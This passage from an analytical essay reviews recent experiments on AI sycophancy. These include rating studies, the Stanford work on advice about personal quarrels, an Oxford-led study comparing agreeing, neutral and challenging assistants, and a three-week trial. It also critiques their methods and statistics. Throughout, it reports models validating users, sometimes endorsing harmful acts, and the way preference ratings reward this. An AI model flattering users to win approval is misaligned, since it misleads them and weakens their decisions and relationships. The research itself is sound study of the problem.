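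Raters who do notice should mark such an assistant down, which may explain why participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* slightly disliked the more sycophantic chatbot. The default chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. The more sycophantic one was 59 points more likely to, so it gave participants less to weigh against their first thoughts. It also flattered them more, which they may simply have found tiresome.

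### An experiment that reveals the answer

*The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran, 2026) describes an experiment, registered in May 2026, that would measure these coefficients. The researchers planned to finish collecting data that month but have not published any results.

The plan calls for 800 American adults from Prolific, in eight groups of 100. Each person answers 40 multiple-choice questions. After each of 30 of these questions, the person sees an answer labelled as the AI's, estimates how likely it is to be correct and rates it from 0 to 5 stars. This would produce 24,000 ratings. Half the groups get English and mathematics questions in the style of the SAT, an American university entrance test. The other half get questions about American demographic groups that people often answer wrongly for political or social reasons.

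The main comparison is between participants who learn the correct answer before they rate the AI's answer and those who learn it afterwards, with half in each group. Ratings from people who don't yet know the correct answer resemble ordinary preference data, since annotators seldom know it either. Ratings from people who already know it are closer to considered preferences. If the extra stars for agreement disappear among those people, raters had been rewarding apparent accuracy, but if wrong answers still get the extra stars, raters had wanted the agreement itself.

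Caprini and colleagues also control how often the AI agrees. When a participant is right, it agrees 75 per cent of the time. When the participant is wrong, it repeats the error 45 per cent of the time in the "high" groups and 25 per cent in the "low" groups. Its accuracy hardly differs between the groups, because it gives mistaken participants the correct answer 44 per cent of the time in the high groups and 47 per cent in the low ones.

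These rates make the worked example fairly realistic. Suppose participants get 70 per cent of the questions right, which is an invented figure. In the high groups, the AI would then be right about 80 per cent of the time when it agrees with them and 39 per cent when it disagrees. In the low groups, the figures would be about 88 and 35 per cent. Agreement is therefore better evidence of correctness in the low groups. Participants who value only correctness should give agreement a bigger bonus there when they don't know the right answers, provided they learn how the AI behaves. Participants who value only agreement would give it the same bonus in both.

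The researchers pay participants for accurate quiz answers and accurate estimates of whether the AI is right, which gives them a reason to be honest. For the star ratings, they adapt a method from hiring research, in which employers rate invented CVs knowing that their ratings will determine which real candidates they hear about. In this experiment, participants rate answers by what they would like from their own assistant. The experiment also measures what they would pay for an AI that fits their ratings. To keep tone from affecting the results, each answer comes with one of ten prepared wordings, which do not vary systematically with whether the answer is correct or agrees with the participant.

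The results are still hard to interpret because, when the AI is correct, the participants it agrees with are the ones who got the question right. Someone who has just learned that she was right may add half a star because she is pleased, which would look like a preference for agreement.

A cleaner test would use only cases where the participant and the AI were both wrong, and compare AI answers that repeated the participant's error with those that made a different one, so that only agreement varied. The data should allow this, because in the low groups the AI repeats the error 25 per cent of the time and makes a different one 28 per cent of the time. But Caprini and colleagues plan their sample using a comparison between wrong answers that agree with the participant and all wrong answers that disagree, including those that contradicted a participant who was right.

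A pilot suggests that the registered study will find a difference. When the truth was revealed, the smallest difference on the broader comparison was 0.62 standard deviations, which is substantial. The registration does not give the direction, so people may either prefer or resent a wrong answer that agrees with them.

Revealing the correct answer also works only if participants believe it. A participant may trust an answer key for a mathematics question but doubt one for a question about immigrants or welfare recipients. She would then keep rating by her own beliefs, and the preference for agreement might look stronger on political questions than it is. If participants estimate whether the AI was right before they see the key, their estimates should help detect this, but can't show whether they believed the key afterwards.

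LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes another experiment, by Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It distinguishes "numerical" sycophancy, in which a model moves its answer towards the user's belief, from "verbal" sycophancy, which is flattery and reassurance. The first stage measures both kinds in leading models. The second exposes people to different levels of them and records how far their opinions shift, and the third looks at the quality of their decisions. The project is still under way and has no published results.

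Raux and Zuo vary both kinds of sycophancy in the AI's answers, and they ask people how confident they were at the start and how much of the sycophancy they recognise. This could show whether people discount an answer once they notice it is sycophantic. They also study how much weight people give the AI's answer, so the project addresses people's beliefs more directly than their preferences. Raux doubts that sycophancy is always harmful and compares it to a friend's advice, which people may take better when it is given kindly.

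## Advice about a real quarrel: the Stanford experiments

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, studies advice about personal conflicts, such as whether a user owes her sister an apology. Unlike the quiz answers in Caprini and colleagues' study, such advice can't be checked against a correct answer. Myra Cheng, who also led the work on *ELEPHANT*, wrote the paper with four colleagues at Stanford and one at Carnegie Mellon University. The team first measured how often models side with the user. They then ran three experiments, with a total of 2,405 American participants, to see how people react to an assistant that takes their side and to one that tells them they were wrong.

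### How often models side with the user

The team tested 11 models in 2025, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and seven models that anyone can download. They used three collections of text and measured how often a reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

| Material | Human endorsement | Average model endorsement | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | 87% | Replies that explicitly endorsed or disapproved |
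| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors other users judged to be in the wrong | 0%, by selection | 51% | Verdicts on the posts |
| 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as deception or forgery | No comparison | 47% | Replies that explicitly endorsed or disapproved |

The paper's best-known figure, that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", is a difference in percentage points. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* explains that it covers the requests for advice and the Reddit posts together. According to the counts in the 2025 preprint, the models endorsed 87 per cent of the people asking for advice, 48 points above the human rate. On the Reddit posts the gap was 51 points, and the average of the two gaps, weighted by the number of items, is 49. A relative difference of 49 per cent would put the models' endorsement of advice-seekers at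 only about 58 per cent, and no relative difference can be calculated for the Reddit posts because the human rate there is zero. In relative terms, the models endorsed advice-seekers more than twice as often as people did.

These rates leave out most of the replies. GPT-4o sorted each reply to the advice requests and harmful statements into explicit endorsement, explicit disapproval, implicit endorsement or neutral. Two human annotators agreed 84 per cent of the time when they only had to separate endorsement from disapproval, but 49 per cent of the time when they used all four labels. The team therefore dropped the implicit and neutral replies from its main figures. If we include them, using the preprint's counts, the models explicitly endorsed the harmful act about 10 per cent of the time rather than 47 per cent. GPT-5 took an explicit position on only 8 per cent of the harmful statements.

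In the same recalculation for the advice requests, the models explicitly endorsed the user in about 25 per cent of all replies, compared with 12 per cent for people. The models explicitly disapproved in about 3 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for people, so people were about six times as likely to contradict the person asking. By this count, two of the 11 models endorsed users less often than people did.

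These models are now old. Anthropic more recently found sycophantic behaviour in 25 per cent of Claude's conversations about relationships (quoted in Willison, 2026), but its classifier used different criteria.

### Whether strangers on Reddit are a fair standard

The Reddit posts come from a forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users comment and vote, and the team took the most popular comment's verdict as the forum's. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree because a park had no bins. A user replied in the top comment that parks provide no bins because they expect visitors to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention "commendable".

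The models cleared 51 per cent of the posters whom the forum had blamed, but random guessing between the two permitted verdicts would have cleared half. The test included no other posters, so it can't distinguish a model that favours the user from one with poor judgement. When the models could answer freely, they cleared 56 per cent, but this result has the same problem. *ELEPHANT*'s method of presenting each dispute from both sides gives better evidence of favouritism, because a model that clears both parties is siding with whoever asks.

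Calacci, a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, said that changing the pronouns or tone of these posts can also flip a model's advice, and suggested that the measured rates are "a bit of a floor" for how sycophantic models can be. But some changes would presumably make the models stricter.

In a letter to *Science* titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng (2026) objected that popular comments and expert answers may not reflect how people behave in real social life, where they also flatter each other. This seems right. If you tell someone over a drink about the Christmas you ruined, they are likely to be kinder than an anonymous commenter, and may also know more about your family.

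In a response published with the letter, Cheng's team argued that the right comparison depends on the role people expect an assistant to play. Users treat the same system as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, so no single human standard fits. The team chose people with no stake in the dispute because users often see AI as neutral, and got similar results when they used paid crowdworkers instead of Reddit. They left open whether the gap would be larger or smaller if they compared models with people close to the user. Their answer justifies the comparison for users who want an outside opinion, but it doesn't show how many users want one. Someone looking for the support a friend would give may not think the assistant's agreement excessive.

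### Two assistants with fixed opinions

The team chose four Reddit disputes for the experiments with invented situations, or vignettes. In each dispute, the forum had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. Each participant imagined being the poster, read one reply, wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and answered questions. In one vignette, the poster announces a pregnancy to relatives at a Christmas gathering. The host's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, finds out and can't stop crying. The sycophantic reply assures the poster that this was nobody's fault, while the other blames the poster for the timing and setting.

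In the live experiment, 800 people each discussed a quarrel of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. To qualify, they had to have experienced something "very similar" to one of four examples, such as a partner upset by a visit to an ex's art show or a sibling left out of a party. The team deliberately picked mild conflicts in which either side might have a point. They instructed GPT-4o to regard the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" in some conversations and as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" in the others. In both conditions, they also instructed it to stay polite, respectful and empathetic, and not to suggest any action, such as an apology, unless the user asked about it.

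Neither assistant judged the quarrel on its merits. The paper calls the second one "non-sycophantic", but it would have blamed even a participant who had done nothing wrong, and in that case the first would have been correct to support her. "Validating" and "critical" are more accurate names for the two assistants.

When the team gave the conversations to the standard GPT-4o and GPT-5, these models endorsed users about as often as the validating assistant did. The experiment therefore compares something close to a default assistant with an unusually critical one, so it is a poor test of how people would react to an assistant only somewhat more honest than the ones they had.

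### What changed after one conversation

On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how right or wrong they had been, the quality of the replies, and how likely they were to use the model again for similar questions. Their willingness to repair the relationship was the average of their ratings of three statements, about apologising, doing something to make things better and changing something about themselves. They also rated two kinds of trust from 0 to 7. Performance trust covers qualities such as being capable and dependable, and moral trust covers qualities such as being truthful and having integrity.

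The table gives regression estimates, with 95 per cent confidence intervals, of how many points a validating reply added compared with a critical one. The first vignette experiment used two tones, and its estimates are for the neutral tone only. Averaged over both tones, validation added less to ratings of the assistant, for example 0.54 points for intention to return and 0.42 for quality. The second experiment told participants that replies came from either a person or an AI, and its estimates appear to be for replies attributed to an AI.

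| Outcome | Vignettes, tone varied (804 people) | Vignettes, source varied (801) | Live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willing to repair | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Quality of replies | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Likely to return | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |
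| Performance trust | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Moral trust | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |

Every estimate is in the direction the team predicted, and no interval includes zero. The effects on people's judgement of the dispute were largest in the vignettes, perhaps because readers knew those disputes only from a paragraph, while people who had lived through a quarrel could weigh the assistant's verdict against their own memories. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages, 75 per cent of people who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a validating one.

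The effects on liking are smaller than the paper's percentages suggest. It reports that intention to return was 13 per cent higher for the validating assistant, but this refers to the average rating, not the number of people who planned to come back. The preprint's regressions imply that the live-chat averages were about 4.8 for the critical assistant and 5.4 for the validating one, on a scale of 1 to 7. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts, and the same answers on a scale of 0 to 6 would have produced an increase of 16 per cent.

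In the live chats, participants rated the agreeing assistant higher for quality, at about 5.8 out of 7 on average, compared with about 5.3 for the one that disagreed. Paid participants may rate generously, but after eight rounds with an assistant that treated their behaviour as unjustified, people still rated it well above the midpoint on average.

### A warmer tone and a human label

The first vignette experiment also varied tone. Half the participants read a neutral, machine-like reply, and half read a warm, chatty one that sounded like a close friend. In the Christmas case, the warm critical reply began by saying that honesty was important, "as a friend would", and ended by assuring the poster that things would go better next time.

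Tone made almost no difference to how much the replies changed people's judgement of the dispute, and the team concludes that changing the style is unlikely to work as a remedy. Tone seems to have mattered more for how much people liked the replies. We can calculate the effect of validation for each tone from the preprint's regression.

| Effect of validation on | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
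| Felt in the right | +2.07 | +2.00 |
| Willing to repair | −1.34 | −1.55 |
| Quality of replies | +0.64 | +0.22 |
| Likely to return | +0.83 | +0.26 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.09 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | −0.02 |

When both replies were warm, most of the preference for validation disappeared. Warmth slightly raised the ratings of critical replies and slightly lowered those of validating ones. These estimates come from one experiment, and only the result for moral trust remained statistically significant after the *Science* paper corrected for testing several outcomes. (The paper gives that result as −0.57, but the preprint gives −0.63 for moral trust and −0.57 for intention to return.) Still, the estimates suggest that some of the apparent dislike of disagreement is a dislike of cold delivery. Later experiments test this by varying tone and stance separately.

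The "neutral" replies were not equally neutral either. In the Christmas case, the critical reply told the poster that "such insensitivity likely contributes" to the sister-in-law's distance from the poster's family. This is gratuitously insulting and seems to misread the post, which said that she was not close to her own family. A participant could rate this reply lower for being rude or inaccurate while accepting that the announcement was badly timed.

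In the second vignette experiment, the team reused the neutral AI-written replies but told half the participants that a person had written them. The human label raised intention to return by 0.67 points, quality ratings by 0.64 and moral trust by 1.09. It had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. People can think less of advice because it comes from a machine but still be swayed by it just as much, so telling users that they are talking to an AI, which they usually know anyway, is unlikely to protect them from flattery.

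### Liking validation or disliking blame

The team concludes that users prefer AI that validates them unconditionally. But the gap between the two assistants has two parts:

validating − critical = (validating − neutral) + (neutral − critical)

The first bracket measures how much people like validation, and the second measures how much they dislike being told they behaved badly. For intention to return in the live chat, the two add up to 0.61 points, but the experiment can't show how much comes from each. The whole difference would have come from liking validation if a neutral assistant had scored 4.8, and from disliking blame if it had scored 5.4.

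The paper acknowledges that it lacks a neutral comparison. The team had found that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. This is a real difficulty, since someone who confesses and hears no objection may well feel cleared, but a later study did manage to include a neutral assistant. The lack of a neutral comparison also affects the results on judgement. In the live chat, people who had talked to the critical assistant placed themselves near the middle of the scale, at about 4.1, while those who had talked to the validating one placed themselves at about 5.1. Participants gave these ratings only after the conversation, so the validating assistant may have made people more self-righteous, the critical one may have talked them out of a reasonable view of themselves, or both.

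A third explanation is that participants, like a quiz rater who values only correctness, took agreement as a sign that the assistant was right. The trust ratings are consistent with this, because participants judged the validating assistant more capable as well as more moral. They may even have been correct to treat agreement this way in the live chat, where reasonable people could disagree about the conflict. The vignettes are stronger evidence that they were mistaken, because the forum had blamed the poster, though participants didn't know that.

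Participants' comments suggest that few of them thought in terms of flattery. In the live chat, about 7 per cent of those who had talked to the validating assistant described it, without being asked, as objective or unbiased, and about 8 per cent said so of the critical one. More than nine in ten participants didn't mention objectivity at all, and the preprint calls this analysis limited, so Stanford's article goes too far in concluding that users could not tell when an AI was being too agreeable. Ratings from the second vignette experiment are more informative. Participants who saw the adviser as more objective were also more strongly affected by its validation. That fits the idea that validation works partly because people take it for an independent opinion, but the team did not assign participants to see the adviser as objective, so other differences between them may be responsible.

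The critical letter in *Science* also raised the question of how the team could separate the effects of emotional support and apparent authority. In the part of their reply quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), the team pointed to the tests of tone and perceived objectivity and agreed that separating these factors matters for designing remedies. Their test of tone does show that warmth can't account for the effects on judgement. It doesn't resolve the objection about blame, because in both tones the critical replies told people they were wrong.

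Participants gave all these ratings within minutes of the advice. Someone can resent being told to apologise and be glad a week later that she did. Perry, who wrote the accompanying commentary in *Science*, *In defense of social friction* (2026), told Scientific American that the friction of getting advice from real people "doesn't make us feel good". At the end, the team explained to every live-chat participant that the assistant's stance had been assigned and was not a real judgement. A second rating at that point would have come much closer to measuring considered preferences.

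A stated intention to return is also weak evidence that someone will. Participants answered one question about a model they had used in a paid session and would probably never use again. In ordinary life, they would have to remember the conversation, have another quarrel and choose that assistant over a friend or a rival product. By then, they might also have changed their minds about the advice after making up with the other person or failing to.

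### Why developers might keep the flattery

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* argues from these ratings that market forces are unlikely to correct sycophancy. If users rate validating replies more highly, training on immediate ratings will push models towards validation. If users also intend to come back to validating models, a company that makes its model less validating risks losing them to a competitor. People who rely on a validating model may then talk less to friends who would have disagreed with them, and so hear fewer objections. The paper argues that regulators could require companies to test models for sycophancy before release.

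All three experiments support the first step, within the limits already described. The claim that training on ratings has "likely already" made models more sycophantic is an inference, and Yang and colleagues found that most of the tendency was present before preference training. The step from intention to revenue is the weakest, because these experiments don't measure how many users a developer would lose by disagreeing with them more often when they are wrong. Developers have to decide how often to disagree, rather than choose between an assistant that approves of everything and one that condemns everything.

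The incentive might also be weaker than the headline results suggest. When both replies were warm, validation raised participants' intention to return by only about a quarter of a point, though developers who watch short-term ratings closely would notice that difference.

Technical difficulty is probably not the main obstacle. Cheng's team told Stanford's news service that they can modify models to be less sycophantic, and that even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical. But a more critical model isn't necessarily more accurate, as the assistant in the live chat shows. A developer who wanted honest advice about quarrels would still have to teach the model to recognize when the user is in the right.

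## Choosing between an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging assistant

In the experiments on quarrels, every participant got either validation or blame, so the results could not show whether people like validation or dislike blame. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a working paper from May 2026, adds a neutral assistant. Lujain Ibrahim of the University of Oxford led the work with seven colleagues, including Myra Cheng. They ran five studies with a total of 3,075 adults in the United States and registered their plans in advance. In four of the studies, people discussed personal matters with an assistant, and in one of those four they tried three assistants and chose between them.

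### Three assistants from one model

All three assistants ran on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o and had the same instructions about tone, formatting and conversational style. The sycophantic one also had a hidden instruction to agree with and support the user's views. The team uses "sycophantic" for any active affirmation of what the user thinks, so some of this assistant's agreement was presumably justified.

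The neutral assistant took more work, because a model with no instructions about stance already tends to side with the user. The team had GPT-4o write a reply without such instructions, then had a model remove any validating language. For the challenging assistant, the conversation included a hidden exchange in which a user asks the model to point out contradictions and flaws in their reasoning.

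For example, a nurse might want to leave her ward and train as a carpenter. The sycophantic assistant might tell her that the plan makes sense and that she has clearly thought about it. The neutral one would set out what she stands to gain and lose. The challenging one might point out that building sites also start early, which is her reason for leaving the ward.

If a user prefers the agreeing assistant to the neutral one, she likes being affirmed, and if she prefers the neutral assistant to the challenging one, she dislikes being challenged.

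The team ran benchmark tests, had a language model judge a sample of the conversations, and asked participants how the assistants behaved. All three methods confirmed that the assistants differed as intended. But the editing step may have changed tone as well as stance. "That sounds exhausting" is both validating and warm, so a reply without it may seem colder even if the instructions on tone were identical. Some of the sycophantic assistant's advantage over the neutral one could therefore come from tone.

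As in the quarrel experiments, none of the assistants judged whether the user was right, so participants could not choose one that would support the nurse's plan if it was sound and object to it if it wasn't.

### What 500 people chose

In the choice study, 500 people each described a situation they wanted advice on and discussed it for three turns with each of the three assistants. They saw the assistants only as Models A, B and C, in random order. They then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to, and 273 (54.6 per cent) picked the sycophantic one. Random picking would have given each assistant about a third. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 50 to 59 per cent, so the sycophantic assistant was clearly the favourite, but its majority was narrow.

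The team reports a chi-squared statistic of 103.35, which is only possible if the other two assistants received 125 and 102 votes (25.0 and 20.4 per cent). It isn't clear from the statistic which came second, but the order hardly matters, because chance alone would produce a gap of at least 23 votes about one time in eight.

This comparison is the best evidence so far on whether people like validation or dislike being contradicted. Affirmation drew people to the agreeing assistant. At most a quarter of participants chose the neutral assistant, and about as many chose the challenging one. If people had mainly wanted to avoid challenge, more should have chosen the neutral assistant, because it didn't challenge anyone.

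There are two reasons to interpret these choices carefully. A first choice doesn't show which assistant someone liked least, so many of the 273 may have put the challenging one last. The challenging assistant was also milder than the critical one in the quarrel experiments, which treated the user's behaviour as unjustified. It is easier to be asked to reconsider your reasoning than to be told you behaved badly.

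Participants also gave reasons for their choice. Those who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than either other group to say that it had understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say that theirs was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

The paper's summary slightly overstates the result when it says that people preferred the sycophantic assistant "not for the quality of its advice". The people who preferred each of the three assistants did not differ significantly in how often they said that their favourite gave the most useful advice. Usefulness therefore doesn't explain why the sycophantic assistant won, but the people who chose it may well have thought its advice was good.

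The answers about objectivity suggest that some people can tell the difference between the assistants when they see them side by side, a comparison that participants in the quarrel experiments could not make. A person who has just heard one assistant's case against her plan can more easily notice that another left it out. More than half of the participants still chose the affirming assistant after such a comparison, which makes it harder to attribute the whole preference to ignorance of the alternatives.

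The preference was also stronger in this study than in most preference data. Of the people who chose either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant, 69 to 73 per cent chose the sycophantic one. In the data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded, Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred the more agreeable reply in about 59 per cent of the cases where they had a preference. The gap is unsurprising, since Ibrahim's team designed its assistants to take different stances and had people discuss their own lives, while the crowdworkers compared ordinary replies to all sorts of requests.

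The choice study's result is harder to reconcile with *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, in which participants slightly disliked the more sycophantic chatbot. Those participants' choice of chatbot could affect a later conversation, but only for a randomly selected 1 per cent of them. The choice study's published methods mention no later conversation that depended on the choice.

I doubt such a small chance of a consequence explains the disagreement. The comparison assistants are a more likely cause. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* used a default assistant, whereas Ibrahim's team had removed the flattery from its neutral one. Both results make sense if people enjoy some affirmation but get little from more of it. Testing that would require a default assistant alongside the other three.

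### What people ask of AI and what agreement gives them

Two of the other studies help explain why feeling understood mattered so much. In the first, 228 people described a situation they wanted advice on. About half rated how important various kinds of support would be in a conversation with an AI chatbot, and the rest rated them for a conversation with someone close to them. In the second, 391 people discussed their situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant, then rated how much of each kind of support they had received.

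The team reports the differences as Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual answers. A random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other group about 56 per cent of the time when *d* is 0.2, and about 69 per cent of the time when it is 0.7.

| Kind of support | Wanted more from a close person than from AI | Received more from the sycophantic than from the neutral assistant |
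|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty (confidence about what to do next) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational (practical advice, new perspectives) | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |

People thought care and validation mattered much less in a conversation with AI than in one with a friend or relative. Yet the sycophantic assistant gave them more of both than the neutral assistant did, and its practical advice seemed no better to them. The nurse might go to a chatbot for information about apprenticeships and come away pleased because she felt understood about why she was tired.

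The stated preferences are compatible with the experience people reported, despite the apparent gap. Participants never said they didn't want understanding from an AI, only rated it as less important than people rated it for a close person, so they could still enjoy receiving it. The second study also measured how much understanding people felt they had received, not whether they wanted it. In the choice study, people who picked the sycophantic assistant gave understanding as a reason, which connects the preference to the experience.

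Research on empathy has found a similar pattern. *The AI Empathy Paradox*, on Michael Inzlicht's website, describes four studies led by Joshua Wenger in which people could choose to receive an empathetic response from a human or from ChatGPT. They chose the human 57 to 62 per cent of the time, but after reading the responses, they rated ChatGPT's as more empathetic, more validating and better at making them feel heard. Someone may still reasonably prefer the human, because part of the value of sympathy is that another person took the trouble to give it, and ratings of the words would not measure that.

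So asking people in advance what they want from an assistant probably understates how much they will like affirmation. Their first answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, though. A person can want information from a machine and care from her sister, enjoy getting care from the machine, and still think on reflection the first arrangement was better.

The team next tested whether affirmation changes how people think about turning to somebody else. After talking to one of the same two assistants, 592 people imagined discussing the same problem with a partner, friend or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic assistant expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (*d* = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.27). Both effects are small and concern imagined conversations. If they carry over into real life, the nurse may feel no need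 to discuss carpentry with her sister, and so never hear her sister's objections.

### Three weeks with one assistant

People might tire of constant agreement, so the team also ran a three-week study of 1,364 people, matched to the American population on age, gender and ethnicity. The team randomly assigned them to one of the three assistants or to no AI. Participants in the AI groups had 12 conversations on personal topics, each 7 to 20 turns long. The assistants kept no memory between conversations.

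Participants did not tire of the sycophantic assistant. They consistently felt more understood by their assistant than the other two groups did, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to follow the advice. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks with both the sycophantic and the neutral assistant, but faster with the sycophantic one. Other measures, such as mood, stayed flat or declined slightly.

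People given the sycophantic assistant felt more certain of their views than those given the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those given the neutral one.

Each week, the team also asked people how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assistant and from friends and family. This table compares the sycophantic and neutral groups on that and other outcomes. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two assistants had the same effect.

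| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral | *d* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of friends and family over AI as advisers | 0.37 points smaller, on a 7-point scale | 0.33 | 0.034 |
| Lead of other people over AI in making participants feel understood | 0.13 points instead of 0.56 | 0.52 | below 0.001 |
| Satisfaction with real-life social interactions | 5.51 instead of 5.70, out of 7 | 0.26 | 0.022 |
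| Time spent with others | No significant difference | −0.05 | 0.719 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | −0.18 | 0.295 |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference | 0.01 | 0.861 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No significant difference | 0.09 | 0.263 |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | No significant difference | 0.14 | 0.080 |

The significant effects are small, and those on advice-seeking and social satisfaction are probably smaller than their *d* values imply. With about 340 people in each group, a conventional *d* of 0.33 would give a *p*-value far below 0.034. The team's statistical model probably divides the difference between groups by a measure of spread that leaves out lasting differences between people, which makes *d* larger. Working back from the *p*-values gives a *d* closer to 0.2 for both effects. The raw differences,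 which are easier to interpret, are about a third and a fifth of a point on 7-point scales.

The paper reports that by the end people were "nearly as likely" to seek advice from the sycophantic assistant as from close friends and family. Agreement explains only part of why this gap was so small. People who have just had a dozen conversations with any assistant may more readily think of it as an adviser. The effect of agreement itself is the 0.37-point difference between the sycophantic and neutral assistants.

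Feeling understood seems to account for much of that effect. The team estimated that feeling understood by the AI accounted for 59 per cent of the change in advice-seeking, finding the conversations helpful for 48 per cent and feeling good for 34 per cent. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100 per cent. But the team controlled only which assistant people used, not how understood they felt, so people who felt understood may have differed in other ways.

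The result on social satisfaction deserves the most caution. It was an exploratory measure rather than one of the team's main predictions, and people did not spend less time with others. The team measured satisfaction in weekly surveys, but the people who used no AI filled in only the first and last ones. The sycophantic assistant may have made people less satisfied with their social lives, as the paper's title suggests, or the neutral one may have made them more satisfied.

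One possible explanation was that people who complained about a friend to a sycophantic assistant came away thinking worse of the friend. The team tested this in a separate study with 1,099 people. After one conversation, the sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person more, or see that person's side less, than the neutral one did. This also suggests that much of the effect on how right people felt in the quarrel experiments may have come from the critical assistant, although the questions differed between the two projects.

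The drop-out figures are more encouraging than the ratings for developers who worry that honest assistants will drive people away. Across the three AI groups, 84.3 per cent of participants completed all 12 sessions. The groups did not differ significantly, even though one had its reasoning challenged for three weeks while another heard agreement. Participants were paid, with a 10-dollar bonus for finishing, and had no rival assistant to switch to, so this is weak evidence about a real market. It does suggest that people can tolerate a good deal of challenge even when they would rate a different assistant higher.

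The ratings from the three weeks don't show a considered preference either, because participants gave them without being shown how the advice had turned out. The team analyzed the conversations and found that the sycophantic assistant's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the advice from the other two, and some of it may have left people worse off later.

### The people who did not choose agreement

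In the choice study, 227 people preferred the neutral or the challenging assistant, and between a fifth and a quarter of all participants chose the one that looked for flaws in their reasoning. At a company with hundreds of millions of users, the same share of users would be a large group. A single assistant designed to win the most votes would suit the majority but disappoint this group, which is one argument for letting people set the style themselves.

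Little is known about who these people are. The order in which people tried the assistants did not matter, and their choice did not depend significantly on the topic. But the test for topic was weak. Its degrees of freedom imply 11 topics with about 45 people each, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between, say, career decisions and family arguments.

The team's other studies don't support the idea that lonely or especially agreeable people want affirmation and more secure people want challenge. In the three-week study, the sycophantic assistant's effects on the main outcomes did not vary significantly with the strength of people's social networks, how agreeable they were, or how far they had trusted AI advice beforehand. How often people used AI made no significant difference to how much support they felt they had received from the sycophantic assistant. But these analyses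 would need very large samples to find modest differences, and because people were assigned an assistant, they can't show who would choose which one.

Another clue comes from the PRISM answers, where people with graduate degrees asked for truthfulness more often and men asked for kindness less often. But people wrote those requests in advance, and the first two studies here show that such requests can be poor predictors of what people enjoy.

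The people who most dislike flattery may also be missing from the sample. TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic but it gives me dopamine hits* describes people who set their chatbots to be more direct and others who found the tone so nauseating that they stopped using AI. The article is anecdotal, and its writer also spoke to people who enjoyed the encouragement. But people who have given up on chatbots seem unlikely to sign up for a paid study that requires confiding in three of them, so the study may underestimate how many people want something other than agreement.

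Each person also made only one choice, about one problem. The 227 may generally like an argument, or they may have brought problems on which they wanted a second opinion. The nurse might want to be challenged about carpentry but comforted about her mother's illness. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask the same people to choose again for different problems. If the preference is lasting, users could choose a setting once, but if it changes with the problem, the assistant would have to work out or ask what they want each time.

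Three turns also give a challenging assistant very little time to be useful. It has to start objecting before it knows much about the user, who then has to vote before having time to think about an objection or act on it. The three-week study partly addresses this concern, because people still felt less understood by the challenging assistant in much longer conversations. But each participant had tried only one assistant, so they could not say which of the three they would have kept.

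## Policy discussions and email feedback from an assistant told to put accuracy first

The choice study did not include a default assistant, the kind most people use. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, by Wajiha Naveed and Brandon Fain of Duke University, compares a default assistant with two versions that flatter people more and one that puts accuracy first. Participants discussed public policy or got comments on an email they had written. Unlike the experiments on quarrels, these tasks did not involve judging participants' own conduct.

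### Four versions of one model

All four versions ran on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The default version had no added instructions. The other three had hidden instructions on how to handle the user's claims, express doubt and choose a tone.

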